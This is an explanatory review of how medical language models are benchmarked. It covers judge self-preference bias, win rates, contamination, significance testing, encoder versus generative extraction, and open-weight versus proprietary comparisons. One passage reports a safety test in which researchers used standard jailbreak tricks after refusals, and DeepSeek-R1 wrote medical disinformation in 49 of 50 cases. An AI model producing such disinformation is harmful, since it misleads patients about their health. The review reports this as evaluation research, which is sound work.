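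*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan. Translation alone would have left foreign details in the rubrics, such as the wrong emergency number, so a reply that correctly told a Japanese user to dial 119 could have gone without credit. The study graded 18 models on both the translated and the adapted version. The two rankings were similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817 (1 means an identical order), so about 14 of the 153 pairs of models swapped places. Individual verdicts were less stable, and 17.7% of them flipped among criteria whose wording had changed, compared with 7.3% when the judge regraded the same material. A ranking can therefore look sound even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong.

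Physicians agreed with each other on 75.6% of the Japanese verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.51. The calculation is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement here, so the physicians covered roughly half of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested whether its automated judge was good enough by comparing each of three senior physicians with the other two, then requiring the judge to do about as well as they did. This is a sensible standard, but all 159 answers in the check came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it can't show whether the judge scores answers from other model families differently.

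### Win rate

The benchmarks in Medmarks use several kinds of score, so averaging the results directly would make little sense. Warner and colleagues used a win rate instead. On each benchmark, a model gets 1 for every other model it beats, 0.5 for every tie and 0 for every loss, and the average of these is its win rate for that benchmark. The overall figure is a weighted average:

W = Σ log(N) × w / Σ log(N)

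Here w is the model's win rate on one benchmark and N is the number of questions in that benchmark. The logarithm limits how much more large benchmarks count than small ones. MedQA, a set of US licensing questions, has 1,270 questions in Medmarks and M-ARC has 100, but MedQA's weight is only about 1.6 times as large.

The table below applies the formula to invented scores on these two benchmarks, first with three models and then with a fourth, D.

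| Model | MedQA | M-ARC | Average accuracy | Win rate among A, B and C | Win rate with D included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70.0% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| B | 89% | 70% | 79.5% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | – | 0.46 |

With three models, A comes first because it wins on the larger benchmark. The size of the margins doesn't affect the ranking, even though A leads there by one point and trails B by 20 on the other benchmark. Adding D puts B first, although A's and B's answers haven't changed. D beats A on M-ARC and loses to B on both benchmarks, so adding it lowers A's win rate relative to B's. A model's win rate therefore depends on which other models it is compared with.

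For the multiple-choice and other automatically checkable benchmarks, the published Medmarks figures run from 0.66 for the leading model to 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B, one of the weakest. The formula should produce a much wider range for 71 configurations of very different sizes. The team may have compared models question by question, which would pull every figure towards 0.5. It is therefore safer to use the figures to rank the models than to read 0.66 as meaning that the leading model beats 66% of the others.

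### Format, option order and faulty questions

Even accuracy depends on how a program extracts the answers. In early runs, Warner and colleagues found that models lost points for correct answers in the wrong format. Small models and medical models did this more often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for a short answer. A program that accepted only the requested format would therefore have understated medical models' knowledge.

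The team used a program that accepts the letter, the text of the option, or both, and tries to recognise phrases such as "not C". It still makes mistakes. A correct answer in the middle of a paragraph may count as wrong, and so does a wrong letter followed by the right text.

The order of the answer options can also affect scores, which a study that uses only one order cannot detect. Warner and colleagues ran most of the multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled. Shuffling changed the scores, usually more for small models. On M-ARC, Grok 4's best and worst results were 11 points apart. When the team repeated the test without shuffling, the gap was 2 points, so most of the variation came from the order. The gap fell from 5 points to 3 for GPT-5.1 and from 5 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

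Some questions are faulty. A physician who reviewed samples for Medmarks found a MedMCQA question about the angle of a dental blade whose four options were just the letters A, B, C and D. Another question, from MedQA, depended on a photograph that was missing. (MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams.)

Faults like these lower every model's score but may not change the order. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks and included 12 of the models in most of its analysis. All 12 missed the same 107 questions. On 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer, which suggests that the answer key may be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys for 65 of the 107 questions to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous, along with the keys for 60 other questions on which the leading models had disagreed. Removing all 125 questions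 left the 12 models in the same order.

### What happens without the options?

Nananukul and Kejriwal also removed the answer options from 2,576 questions and asked the models to write their own answers. They left out a benchmark whose answers are always "yes", "no" or "maybe". Mean accuracy for the 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model did worse, by 24 to 40 points, and their ranking changed. The larger model from each developer led the smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and by 13.4 without them. The two MedGemma models had the largest drops overall, 40.0 and 37.6 points, although not on every benchmark.

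The authors conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options. That is probably right, but not all of the 31 points can be explained this way. Some of the drop is the loss of lucky guesses. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest from four options, an accuracy of 82.3% means that it knows about 76.4%:

(0.823 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.764

Under this simple assumption, about 6 of the 31 points come from guessing. Some questions also make little sense without their options. One asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar, so a model could give one of many true statements and still not match the answer key.

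The new format also needed a judge, Claude Sonnet 5. No Claude model was among the 14, so the judge could not favour its own answers. An independent veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts on written answers and agreed with 49. This makes large grading errors unlikely, though 50 verdicts are too few to show whether it graded 12 models equally fairly.

### Do LLM judges favour their own answers?

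LLM judges differ in how severely they mark. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), five models rated 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma 3 27B's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the panel's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for wrong or outdated information were only 0.4 times the average. Severity need not change a ranking if the same judge marks every model. Favouritism is more serious because it raises some models' scores and not others.

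Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested for favouritism with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked on OpenEvidence. Then each model ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. The measure of bias for one answer is

bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from its own model)

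If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +3. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model does not appear biased merely because it writes good answers.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ansari and colleagues' results imply that Sol's average rank was about 1.7 when it judged itself and 4.7 when the other seven judged it. If Sol had been the only judge, it would have appeared to be one of the best models in the group instead of an average one.

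Hiding the models' names doesn't remove this bias. Revealing them actually reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. The bias was about the same when the judges had no rubric. Most likely, a model ranks answers more highly when their style or content resembles what it would write itself. But Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review, so a model may still sometimes be right about its own answer when the other seven are wrong.

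Using a rubric of separate yes-or-no criteria seems to reduce self-preference bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found much stronger bias when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria one at a time. Some bias remained even for criteria a program can verify, such as whether a text contains commas.

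On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five models, after adjusting for the judge's general strictness. Gemma 3 4B added almost 11 points out of 100 to its own score and GPT-5 added between 4 and 5, while the Llama models showed no clear bias. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more prone to this bias than criteria about accuracy.

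These results raise the question of whether HealthBench, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its grader, favours other OpenAI models. Pombal and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1, but they found that GPT-5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each slightly underrated the other. So a judge that favours itself does not necessarily favour its whole family, although the Gemma judges did tend to overrate other Gemma models.

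### What panels of judges repair

A panel reduces the influence of any one judge. Suppose five judges give an answer harm scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. The mean is 0.3 but the median is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if the last score were 1.0. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa use the median for this reason. But if the fifth judge has noticed a real danger that the others missed, the median won't reflect it.

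Averaging across judges also reduces the effect of a model's bias towards its own answers. In an eight-model panel, only one judge marks its own answer, so Sol's bias of 2.94 places shrinks to about 0.37. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference without removing it. Excluding any judge that is also being tested would remove the remaining bias, but researchers don't always do this. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Ministral-14B wrote all the answers and was also one of the five judges.

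A panel of judges can't correct a preference that all its members share. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher. Longer answers may be more complete, so this may not be entirely bias, but only a comparison with people's judgments, not a larger panel, can show how much of it is. When choosing judges for Medmarks, Warner and colleagues asked volunteers to compare the candidates' verdicts without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers rejected Gemini 3 Flash for numerical ratings because it was far too generous.

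### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. The model may then score well without understanding the subject. Most medical benchmarks are public and easy to find online.

Contamination can favour some families over others. A benchmark from 2021 has had more time to enter the training data of a model trained in 2026 than that of one trained in 2022, and developers differ in how carefully they filter their data. Eight of the Medmarks benchmarks also come with separate practice questions for training, including 182,822 for MedMCQA. Using these is legitimate, but it has a similar effect, because it makes a model more familiar with the style of the exam than a rival that was not trained on them.

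Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most models, so they look for indirect signs that it included the test questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The idea is that a model is unlikely to produce a specific clinical case from four options unless it was trained on that case. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, compared with 9.3% for the weakest model.

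On average, accuracy was 88.4% on questions the model could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others. Even if memory explained the whole 7.4-point gap, it would add only about 2 points to the overall score of a model that can reconstruct 27% of the questions, and 0.7 points to that of a model that can reconstruct 9%. That would not explain a score above 90%, but it could change the ranking of models a point apart.

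Both figures are uncertain. A capable model might work out a question from its unusual answer options without having seen it, and easy questions may be easier to answer and to reconstruct. A model may also have seen a question and still fail to reproduce it. The best protection against prior exposure is to use newly written questions that stay private until the test.

### Is a six-point lead real?

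Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. A gets 82 right and B gets 76. The totals leave out how often the two models were right on the same questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 68 | 14 |
| A wrong | 8 | 10 |

The 78 questions on which both were right or both were wrong do not help to separate the models. That leaves 22, of which A won 14 and B won 8. If the models were equally good, each of these would be like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test asks how often 22 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8, in either direction:

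p = 2 × P(14 or more heads in 22 tosses) ≈ 0.29

A gap this large would appear about 29% of the time between equally good models. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when this probability, p, is below 0.05. To reach that threshold, A would have needed to get at least 17 of the 22 disputed questions right.

The same totals can lead to a different conclusion. If A had been right on every question B got right and on six more, the scores would still be 82 and 76, but A would be right on all six disputed questions and the p-value would be 0.03. Readers cannot run this test if a paper reports only the totals.

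More questions also make it easier to detect a real difference. If the proportions in the table held for 400 questions, p would be about 0.01. Nananukul and Kejriwal could not separate their four leading models even with 1,273 MedQA questions, on which the models scored between 94.0% and 94.7%. The models' 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of accuracy reasonably compatible with the results, overlapped on every benchmark. A paired test could still find a difference despite the overlap, but with gaps this small the models' exact order means little.

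### Six models make fifteen comparisons

The problem grows with the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

The tests aren't independent, because each model appears in five of them, so 54% is only a rough guide. Still, if a paper tests every pair and highlights the one "significant" result, that result may well be noise.

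The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 15 tests, a result needs a p-value below about 0.003 to count as significant. Ansari and colleagues used Holm's method, which applies that limit to the smallest p-value and then relaxes it step by step for the others. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences.

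### Repeated runs

A model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Repeating the test shows how much the score varies as a result, and the average score is steadier than the score from any single run. For example, Hisada and colleagues collected three replies to each conversation.

But repeated runs do not create new questions. If a team puts the same 100 questions to A and B ten times and treats the results as 1,000 separate questions, the 14-to-8 split could become 140 to 80, with a p-value below 0.001. The extra runs would tell the team more about how the models do on these 100 questions, but not how they would do on others. It is better to average the runs for each question first, then compare the models across the 100 questions.

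### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

A leads B by 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +15 (p = 0.29). The data are compatible with B being slightly better, with no difference, and with A being better by a margin that would matter to patients, so the test does not show that the two perform equally well.

To show that two models are equivalent, researchers must decide the largest difference that would not matter, say 5 points, and get a confidence interval that lies entirely between −5 and +5. With 100 questions and this much disagreement between the models, the interval is about 18 points wide, so no result could have met that standard. Even if A and B had the same score, showing equivalence would have taken about 340 questions.

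## How do BERT-type models compare with generative ones?

A BERT-type model trained on labelled examples usually extracts facts from medical text more accurately than a generative model given only a prompt. Training the generative model on the same examples can reverse that result. Generative models score much higher on exam questions.

### What medical encoders learn from

BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, which contain few hospital notes. BioBERT's developers continued BERT's training on PubMed abstracts and on full papers from PubMed Central, a free archive. One version of ClinicalBERT starts from BioBERT and adds notes from MIMIC-III, an American database of hospital records. PubMedBERT's developers trained their model from scratch. According to *Pretraining effective T5 generative models for clinical and biomedical applications*, they used only PubMed abstracts for both the training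 and the vocabulary, so the model splits fewer medical terms into pieces. GatorTron's training data combines notes from University of Florida Health with MIMIC-III, PubMed papers and Wikipedia. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* lists 354 million parameters for GatorTron's base version and 107 million for BioBERT.

Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained BioClinical ModernBERT, a more recent encoder, on 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical papers and 2.8 billion tokens of clinical text. It reads up to 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 512 for BioBERT, so it can take in a whole clinical note. On a test of identifying conditions from long notes, BioBERT scored 26.6 out of 100, ModernBERT (the same design without the medical training) scored 48.4, and BioClinical ModernBERT scored 58.1. More of the gain came from the newer design than from the medical text.

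### How fine-tuning works

To train a model to find drug names, researchers first label every word in a set of sentences by hand. B marks the first word of a name, I marks a later word in the same name, and O marks everything else:

| Started | warfarin | sodium | for | atrial | fibrillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-drug | I-drug | O | B-disease | I-disease |

The model learns a list of numbers for each label and compares it with Tᵢ, the list that BERT produces for word i. The formula for locating an answer in a passage then gives P, the probability of each label, summing over labels instead of words. Training lowers −log P for the correct label, a penalty that is 2.3 when P is 0.1 and 0.1 when P is 0.9. With five labels, the new lists contain 3,840 numbers, which training adjusts along with the 110 million parameters already in the smaller BERT.

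Devlin and colleagues classified whole texts by placing a marker at the start of each one and using the marker's list of numbers in place of Tᵢ, with one label per category. Each of their fine-tuning runs takes at most a few hours on a graphics processor.

Researchers usually score extraction with F1, and many count a name as correct only if its boundaries match exactly. Suppose a note contains ten drug names, and a model finds eight exactly, misses one, and returns "warfarin" for "warfarin sodium". The shortened name counts as both a false positive and a miss, so F1 is 16/19, or 0.84. If partial matches counted, F1 would be 18/19, or 0.95.

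### The 12-dataset benchmark

The most detailed comparison is now partly out of date. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with Llama 2 and the biomedical model PMC LLaMA. Its 12 public datasets cover six tasks and come mostly from research papers, not patients' records.

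The team prompted the GPT models and Llama 2 with no examples, one example or five, and separately fine-tuned the two Llama models on each dataset. For the older approach, they used the best published scores from fine-tuned BERT or BART models. BART is an encoder-decoder model, so it can write summaries. These scores were a strong baseline because the models' developers had often added refinements well beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

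Hou, Zhan and colleagues later ran GPT-5 on most of the same datasets in *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025), which they updated as *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (2026). The table combines the results. Scores are F1 in the first six rows, accuracy in the next two, and ROUGE-L in the last four. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference text's wording the output reproduces in the same order.

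| Task (dataset) | Labelled training examples | Fine-tuned BERT or BART | GPT-4, best of three prompts | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | GPT-5, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find chemical names (BC5CDR) | 4,560 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Find disease names (NCBI-disease) | 5,424 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Classify chemical–protein relations (ChemProt) | 19,460 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
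| Classify drug interactions (DDI2013) | 18,779 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Label cancer topics (HoC) | 1,108 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Label COVID-19 topics (LitCovid) | 24,960 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Answer licensing questions (MedQA) | 10,178 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Answer research questions (PubMedQA) | 190,142 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | – |
| Summarise one paper (PubMed) | 117,108 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
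| Summarise several papers (MS^2) | 14,188 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Simplify reviews (Cochrane) | 3,568 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Simplify papers (PLOS) | 26,124 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Fine-tuned BERT and BART models beat every prompted model on ten of the 12 datasets. They lost on the other two, which test question answering. On one of these, MedQA, the BERT-type model answered only 42% of questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

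Much of the gap in finding names comes from training rather than model design. Llama 2 scored 0.48 on disease names with five examples in the prompt and 0.87 after fine-tuning, close to BERT's 0.91. Thousands of labelled examples teach a model where annotators mark the end of a name, which a short prompt can't fully convey. Chen, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such datasets suit fine-tuned models better. But even after fine-tuning, Llama 2 trailed BERT by 27 points on chemical–protein relations.

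ROUGE-L exaggerates BART's lead in summarisation because it gives a correct summary a lower score when its wording differs from the reference summary. Two doctors in training rated 50 summaries without knowing which model had written them. They rated GPT-4 slightly higher than BART for accuracy (4.83 against 4.76 out of 5) and higher for readability (4.73 against 4.05), but lower for completeness (3.57 against 4.02).

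GPT-5 narrowed most of the extraction gaps without closing them, except on drug interactions, where both it and the older GPT-4o matched the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 had scored 0.33 there, and no other dataset shows such a jump, so the result needs confirming. Hou and colleagues describe a sharp fall on the PLOS papers, from 0.486 for GPT-4 to 0.221 for GPT-5, but this probably reflects a copying error. In the original results, GPT-4 scored only 0.241 on that dataset, and 0.486 is its average across all 12.

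### Encoders against newer generative models

Sounack and colleagues tested BioClinical ModernBERT only against other encoders, so it has no direct comparison with generative models. Comparing its scores with a chatbot's scores from another paper is unreliable. For example, BioBERT scores 89.5 on ChemProt in their study, while the BioBERT-based system in the 12-dataset benchmark scores 73. This is probably mainly because Sounack and colleagues gave common categories more weight, whereas the benchmark counted every category equally.

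Three other teams have compared the two approaches directly. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara et al., 2026) used Japanese case reports. *Clinical named entity recognition in the Portuguese language* (de Almeida, da Silva et al., 2026) used clinical notes from Brazil. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) used discharge summaries from an American hospital and English sentences about drug side effects. The table gives the best F1 for each approach.

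| Study and task | Labelled training examples | Encoder | Prompted generative model | Fine-tuned generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues: 113 kinds of clinical detail | 1,672 sentences | 0.84 | 0.34 (MedGemma-27B) | 0.91 (Llama-3.3-70B) |
| de Almeida and colleagues: 12 kinds of clinical detail | About 600 notes | 0.76 (mmBERT) | 0.69 (GPT-5) | – |
| Kondadadi and Ortega: does the sentence report a side effect? | About 16,500 sentences | 0.91 (BioBERT) | 0.77 (GPT-5-nano) | – |
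| Kondadadi and Ortega: did the treatment help, harm or neither? | 2,225 cases | 0.89 (ClinicalBERT) | 0.97 (GPT-5-nano) | – |

In the Japanese study, whether BERT or the generative models scored higher depended on the limit on the generative models' output. With a limit of 900 tokens, the eight larger fine-tuned generative models scored between 0.82 and 0.83, just below BERT. With limits of 2,600 or 4,096 tokens, the same models scored between 0.88 and 0.91. The sentences contained about 35 labelled details each, and a generative model has to write out every one. The output for about a fifth of the sentences reached the 900-token limit, and these sentences contained half of all the details. An encoder such as BERT labels the input words directly, so its output can't be cut off in this way. The generative models' lead at the higher limits is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama-3.3-70B scored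 0.08 higher than one of the BERT models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.11.

Two 2025 papers also favour fine-tuned generative models. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?*, a fine-tuned GPT-4o scored highest, but BERT was fastest. *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction*, which compared BERT and GatorTron with models such as Llama 3.1, recommends generative models fine-tuned with a method that changes few of their parameters.

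The Portuguese result is less certain than the table suggests. GPT-5 beat five of the nine encoders, so the comparison depends on which encoder a hospital picks. When de Almeida and colleagues divided the notes into training and test sets at random, instead of spreading the rare categories evenly, mmBERT's score fell from 0.76 to 0.69, a drop as large as its lead over GPT-5. The team also reported each encoder at the probability cut-off that gave its highest F1, apparently on the test notes, which inflates the encoders' scores.

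GPT-5-nano's win on treatment outcomes may instead reflect a test that favoured generative models. Kondadadi and Ortega took their reference answers from two other generative models, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, which may label notes much as GPT-5-nano does. They kept only the cases on which the two agreed. This removed 16% of the cases, probably including many of the hardest, so the test may be too easy. The remaining labels are probably sound, since an expert who checked 139 of them agreed with all of them.

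A high score on one dataset may not carry over to another, even for the same task. In *Integrating Wound Images and Clinical Text for Pressure Injury Assessment*, BERT identified the stage of a pressure sore from text with 99.5% accuracy on the test set. On separate validation data, BERT and the other conventional text models were between 16% and 20% accurate, probably because they had learned patterns specific to one set of notes.

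None of these comparisons includes a model from the GPT-6 generation, so the gap between encoders and the best prompted models may now be smaller.

### Labelled examples, cost and speed

GPT-5 took an average of 18 seconds per Portuguese note at its lowest reasoning setting and 116 seconds at medium. De Almeida and colleagues put the cost at $9.57 and $84.01 per 1,000 notes, respectively. The extra reasoning raised F1 only from 0.66 to 0.69. The encoders ran on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

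Encoders are much faster than generative models. On a single data-centre processor, the base version of BioClinical ModernBERT handles about 75,000 tokens a second, so 1,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each would take about 13 seconds. Users can shorten the wait with GPT-5 by sending many notes at once, but this doesn't reduce the cost.

Hou and colleagues give a far lower price for GPT-5, $0.0019 per 1,000 items. At their quoted rate of $0.625 per million input tokens, that would pay for about three tokens per item, so $0.0019 is more plausibly the price of a single item.

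These figures leave out the cost of labelling. De Almeida and colleagues needed five medical students and a doctor to label a second dataset of 500 breast cancer notes. A prompted model needs only a handful of examples, so it may be cheaper for a small job or one whose categories keep changing. Labelling soon pays for itself when there are millions of notes and a fixed list of categories.

### Extraction and advice are different skills

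An encoder's extraction score is not evidence that chatbots give good or bad advice. None of the benchmark's 12 datasets contains a patient asking for help. The closest are the two simplification tasks, where a model rewrites a text that is already correct and doesn't have to request missing information.

A model that answers medical questions well may still be unreliable at extraction. GPT-5 answered 96% of the licensing questions correctly but scored 0.69 on disease names, noticeably below a far smaller encoder. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used open-weight generative models to try to reproduce a manual review of 10,659 hospital patients' records. Llama 3.2 3B found 97% of the conditions the reviewers recorded, but only 40% of the conditions it reported were correct. A hospital that wants to use a chatbot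 to fill in a registry therefore needs a test of the chatbot on that task.

### Encoders alongside chatbots

Encoders can still affect the advice a patient receives from a chatbot, commonly through retrieval. An encoder turns the question and every passage in a document collection into lists of numbers, and software uses these to find the passages closest to the question and pass them to the chatbot. Chen, Hu and colleagues used a similar method to choose examples for GPT-4's prompts. On the COVID-19 topics, five examples chosen for their similarity to the test item raised GPT-4's F1 to 0.71, from 0.61 with five fixed examples.

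Encoders can also find names and other identifying details, so a hospital can remove them before sending a note to an outside service. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) fine-tuned BERT, ClinicalBERT and ModernBERT to do this.

Another option is to let an encoder handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a generative model. Kondadadi and Ortega trained a small statistical model to predict, from BioBERT's confidence and the wording of a sentence, when BioBERT was likely to be wrong. Sending 7% of the side-effect sentences to GPT-5-nano raised F1 from 0.911 to 0.928, although GPT-5-nano was worse than BioBERT overall. A simpler rule, which sent GPT-5-nano any sentence where BioBERT was less than 95% confident, reached 0.921. With 500 test sentences, the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

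Finally, encoders can sort patients and their messages. *A pre-trained language model approach for triaging surgical patients* used them to identify patients suitable for a nurse's phone assessment before surgery, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications* compared BioBERT, ClinicalBERT and GPT-4o on outpatients' messages. Sorting mistakes matter however good the chatbot is. BioBERT found 88% of the sentences that reported side effects. An encoder that found urgent messages at the same rate would leave 12 in every 100 of them in the routine queue.

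## How do open-weight models compare with proprietary ones?

On medical exam questions, the best open-weight models now score only slightly below the best proprietary ones. When models write their own answers to clinical cases, OpenAI's proprietary models keep a larger lead, but several open-weight models do better than the Google and Anthropic models in the same tests. Open-weight models range from those that run on a laptop to those that need a room of specialised hardware, and they differ from each other far more than the best of them differ from the best proprietary models.

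### From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

In 2023, the gap between open-weight and proprietary models was wide. In Chen, Hu and colleagues' 12-dataset benchmark, GPT-4 scored 77% on MedQA, while a fine-tuned Llama 2 scored 45%.

Less than two years later, an open-weight model matched GPT-4 on a harder test. Gaige's *Open-Source AI Matches Top Proprietary LLM in Solving Tough Medical Cases* describes the study, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2025. A team led by Harvard Medical School gave Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 92 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An earlier study had tested GPT-4 on 70 of them. The other 22 appeared after Llama's training ended, so the model could not have memorised them.

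Llama named the correct diagnosis in 70% of cases and ranked it first in 41%, compared with 64% and 37% for GPT-4. Llama did no worse on the 22 newer cases (73% and 45%), so its results are unlikely to come from having seen the cases in training. Its lead over GPT-4 is too small to mean much, because GPT-4's figures seem to come from the 70 older cases, where six percentage points is about four cases.

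Llama 3.1 came out about 16 months after GPT-4, and by the time the study appeared, OpenAI had released o1, a stronger reasoning model. So an open-weight model had caught up with an older proprietary model, but not necessarily the best one available.

### DeepSeek-R1 in clinical decisions

DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 within weeks of the full version of OpenAI's proprietary o1. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 80 cases from a cardiothoracic surgery department in Guangzhou. Each case involved at least two organ systems and had conflicting or uncertain treatment options. The hospital's case database is private, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on it. Two surgeons, who did not know which model had written each plan, rated from 1 to 5 how closely it matched a specialist panel's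 decisions.

R1 averaged 4.19 and o1 4.15, a negligible difference (p = 0.70). GPT-4o followed with 3.76, then Kimi (3.48), Gemini (2.96) and two sizes of Llama 3 (2.86 and 2.70). Open-weight models therefore took first place and the last two places. R1 and o1 are reasoning models and GPT-4o is not, which probably explains more of the ranking than whether a model's weights are open. The surgeons found wrong or unsupported statements in 6 of R1's 80 plans and 5 of o1's, compared with 13 to 25 for Gemini and the Llama models.

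*Benchmark evaluation of DeepSeek large language models in clinical decision-making* (Sandmann, Hegselmann and Varghese, 2025) used 125 patient cases and found that DeepSeek's models did as well as proprietary ones, and sometimes better. A later review, *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, gives a p-value of 0.31 for the study's comparison of R1 with GPT-4o, so the study found no clear difference between those two models.

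Results against o1 were more mixed elsewhere. Tordjman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative benchmarking of the DeepSeek large language model on medical tasks*, found that R1 set out its reasoning better than o1 but summarised reports less well. On US licensing questions, R1 scored 92% and o1 95%. (*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* repeats these scores but attributes the 95% to GPT-4o.)

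*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* tested seven models on admission notes from ten Chinese hospitals. The researchers selected 50 of 200 records, covering 14 specialties, and asked each model for a diagnosis without showing it the doctors' own. After they excluded three flawed notes, DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot tied for first, each diagnosing 30 of 47 cases correctly (64%). With so few cases, either model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 76%.

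R1 was easier to misuse than the Copilot model. The researchers asked each model for convincing medical disinformation, such as a text arguing that smoking is good for health, and tried standard tricks when a model refused. R1 complied in 49 of 50 cases and the Copilot model in 35.

These results may not carry over to hospitals that run DeepSeek themselves. More than 820 Chinese hospitals had adopted DeepSeek by May 2025, but the researchers used its public service and translated the records from Chinese into English. They also ran the tests in February and March 2025, about 20 months before publication.

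Smaller studies also tend to favour DeepSeek. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 353 articles from 2025. Of 283 comparisons with other models, 44.5% were favourable to DeepSeek and 25.8% were unfavourable. But the reviewers rated two-thirds of the articles as low-quality evidence and only 6.8% as high-quality. In one favourable example, *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, experts rated answers to just 30 questions about weight-loss surgery.

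### The large comparisons of 2026

Four benchmarks from 2026 give a broader view, because each puts many tasks or many models through the same procedure.

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) covers the widest range of tasks. Its 37 benchmarks include exam questions, discharge notes and billing codes. The team keeps 14 of the datasets private, partly so that developers can't train on them. It compares only nine models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

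*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces GlobMed-Bench and tests 12 proprietary and 44 open-weight models on it in 12 languages. Four of the benchmark's six datasets contain multiple-choice questions, and in the other two, models must judge whether one statement follows from another.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 real cases, in English and Chinese, from online medical communities. All the cases come from discussions from January 2023 onwards in which a verified physician had replied. A small Qwen model turned the physicians' advice into about six scoring criteria per case, and GPT-4.1 used these to grade written answers from 38 models.

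For Medmarks, Warner and colleagues tested five proprietary and 56 open-weight models on 19 benchmarks with checkable answers. They then gave 12 of these models open-ended tasks, with other language models as judges.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedHELM | Win rate | o3-mini, 66% | DeepSeek-R1, 66% | None |
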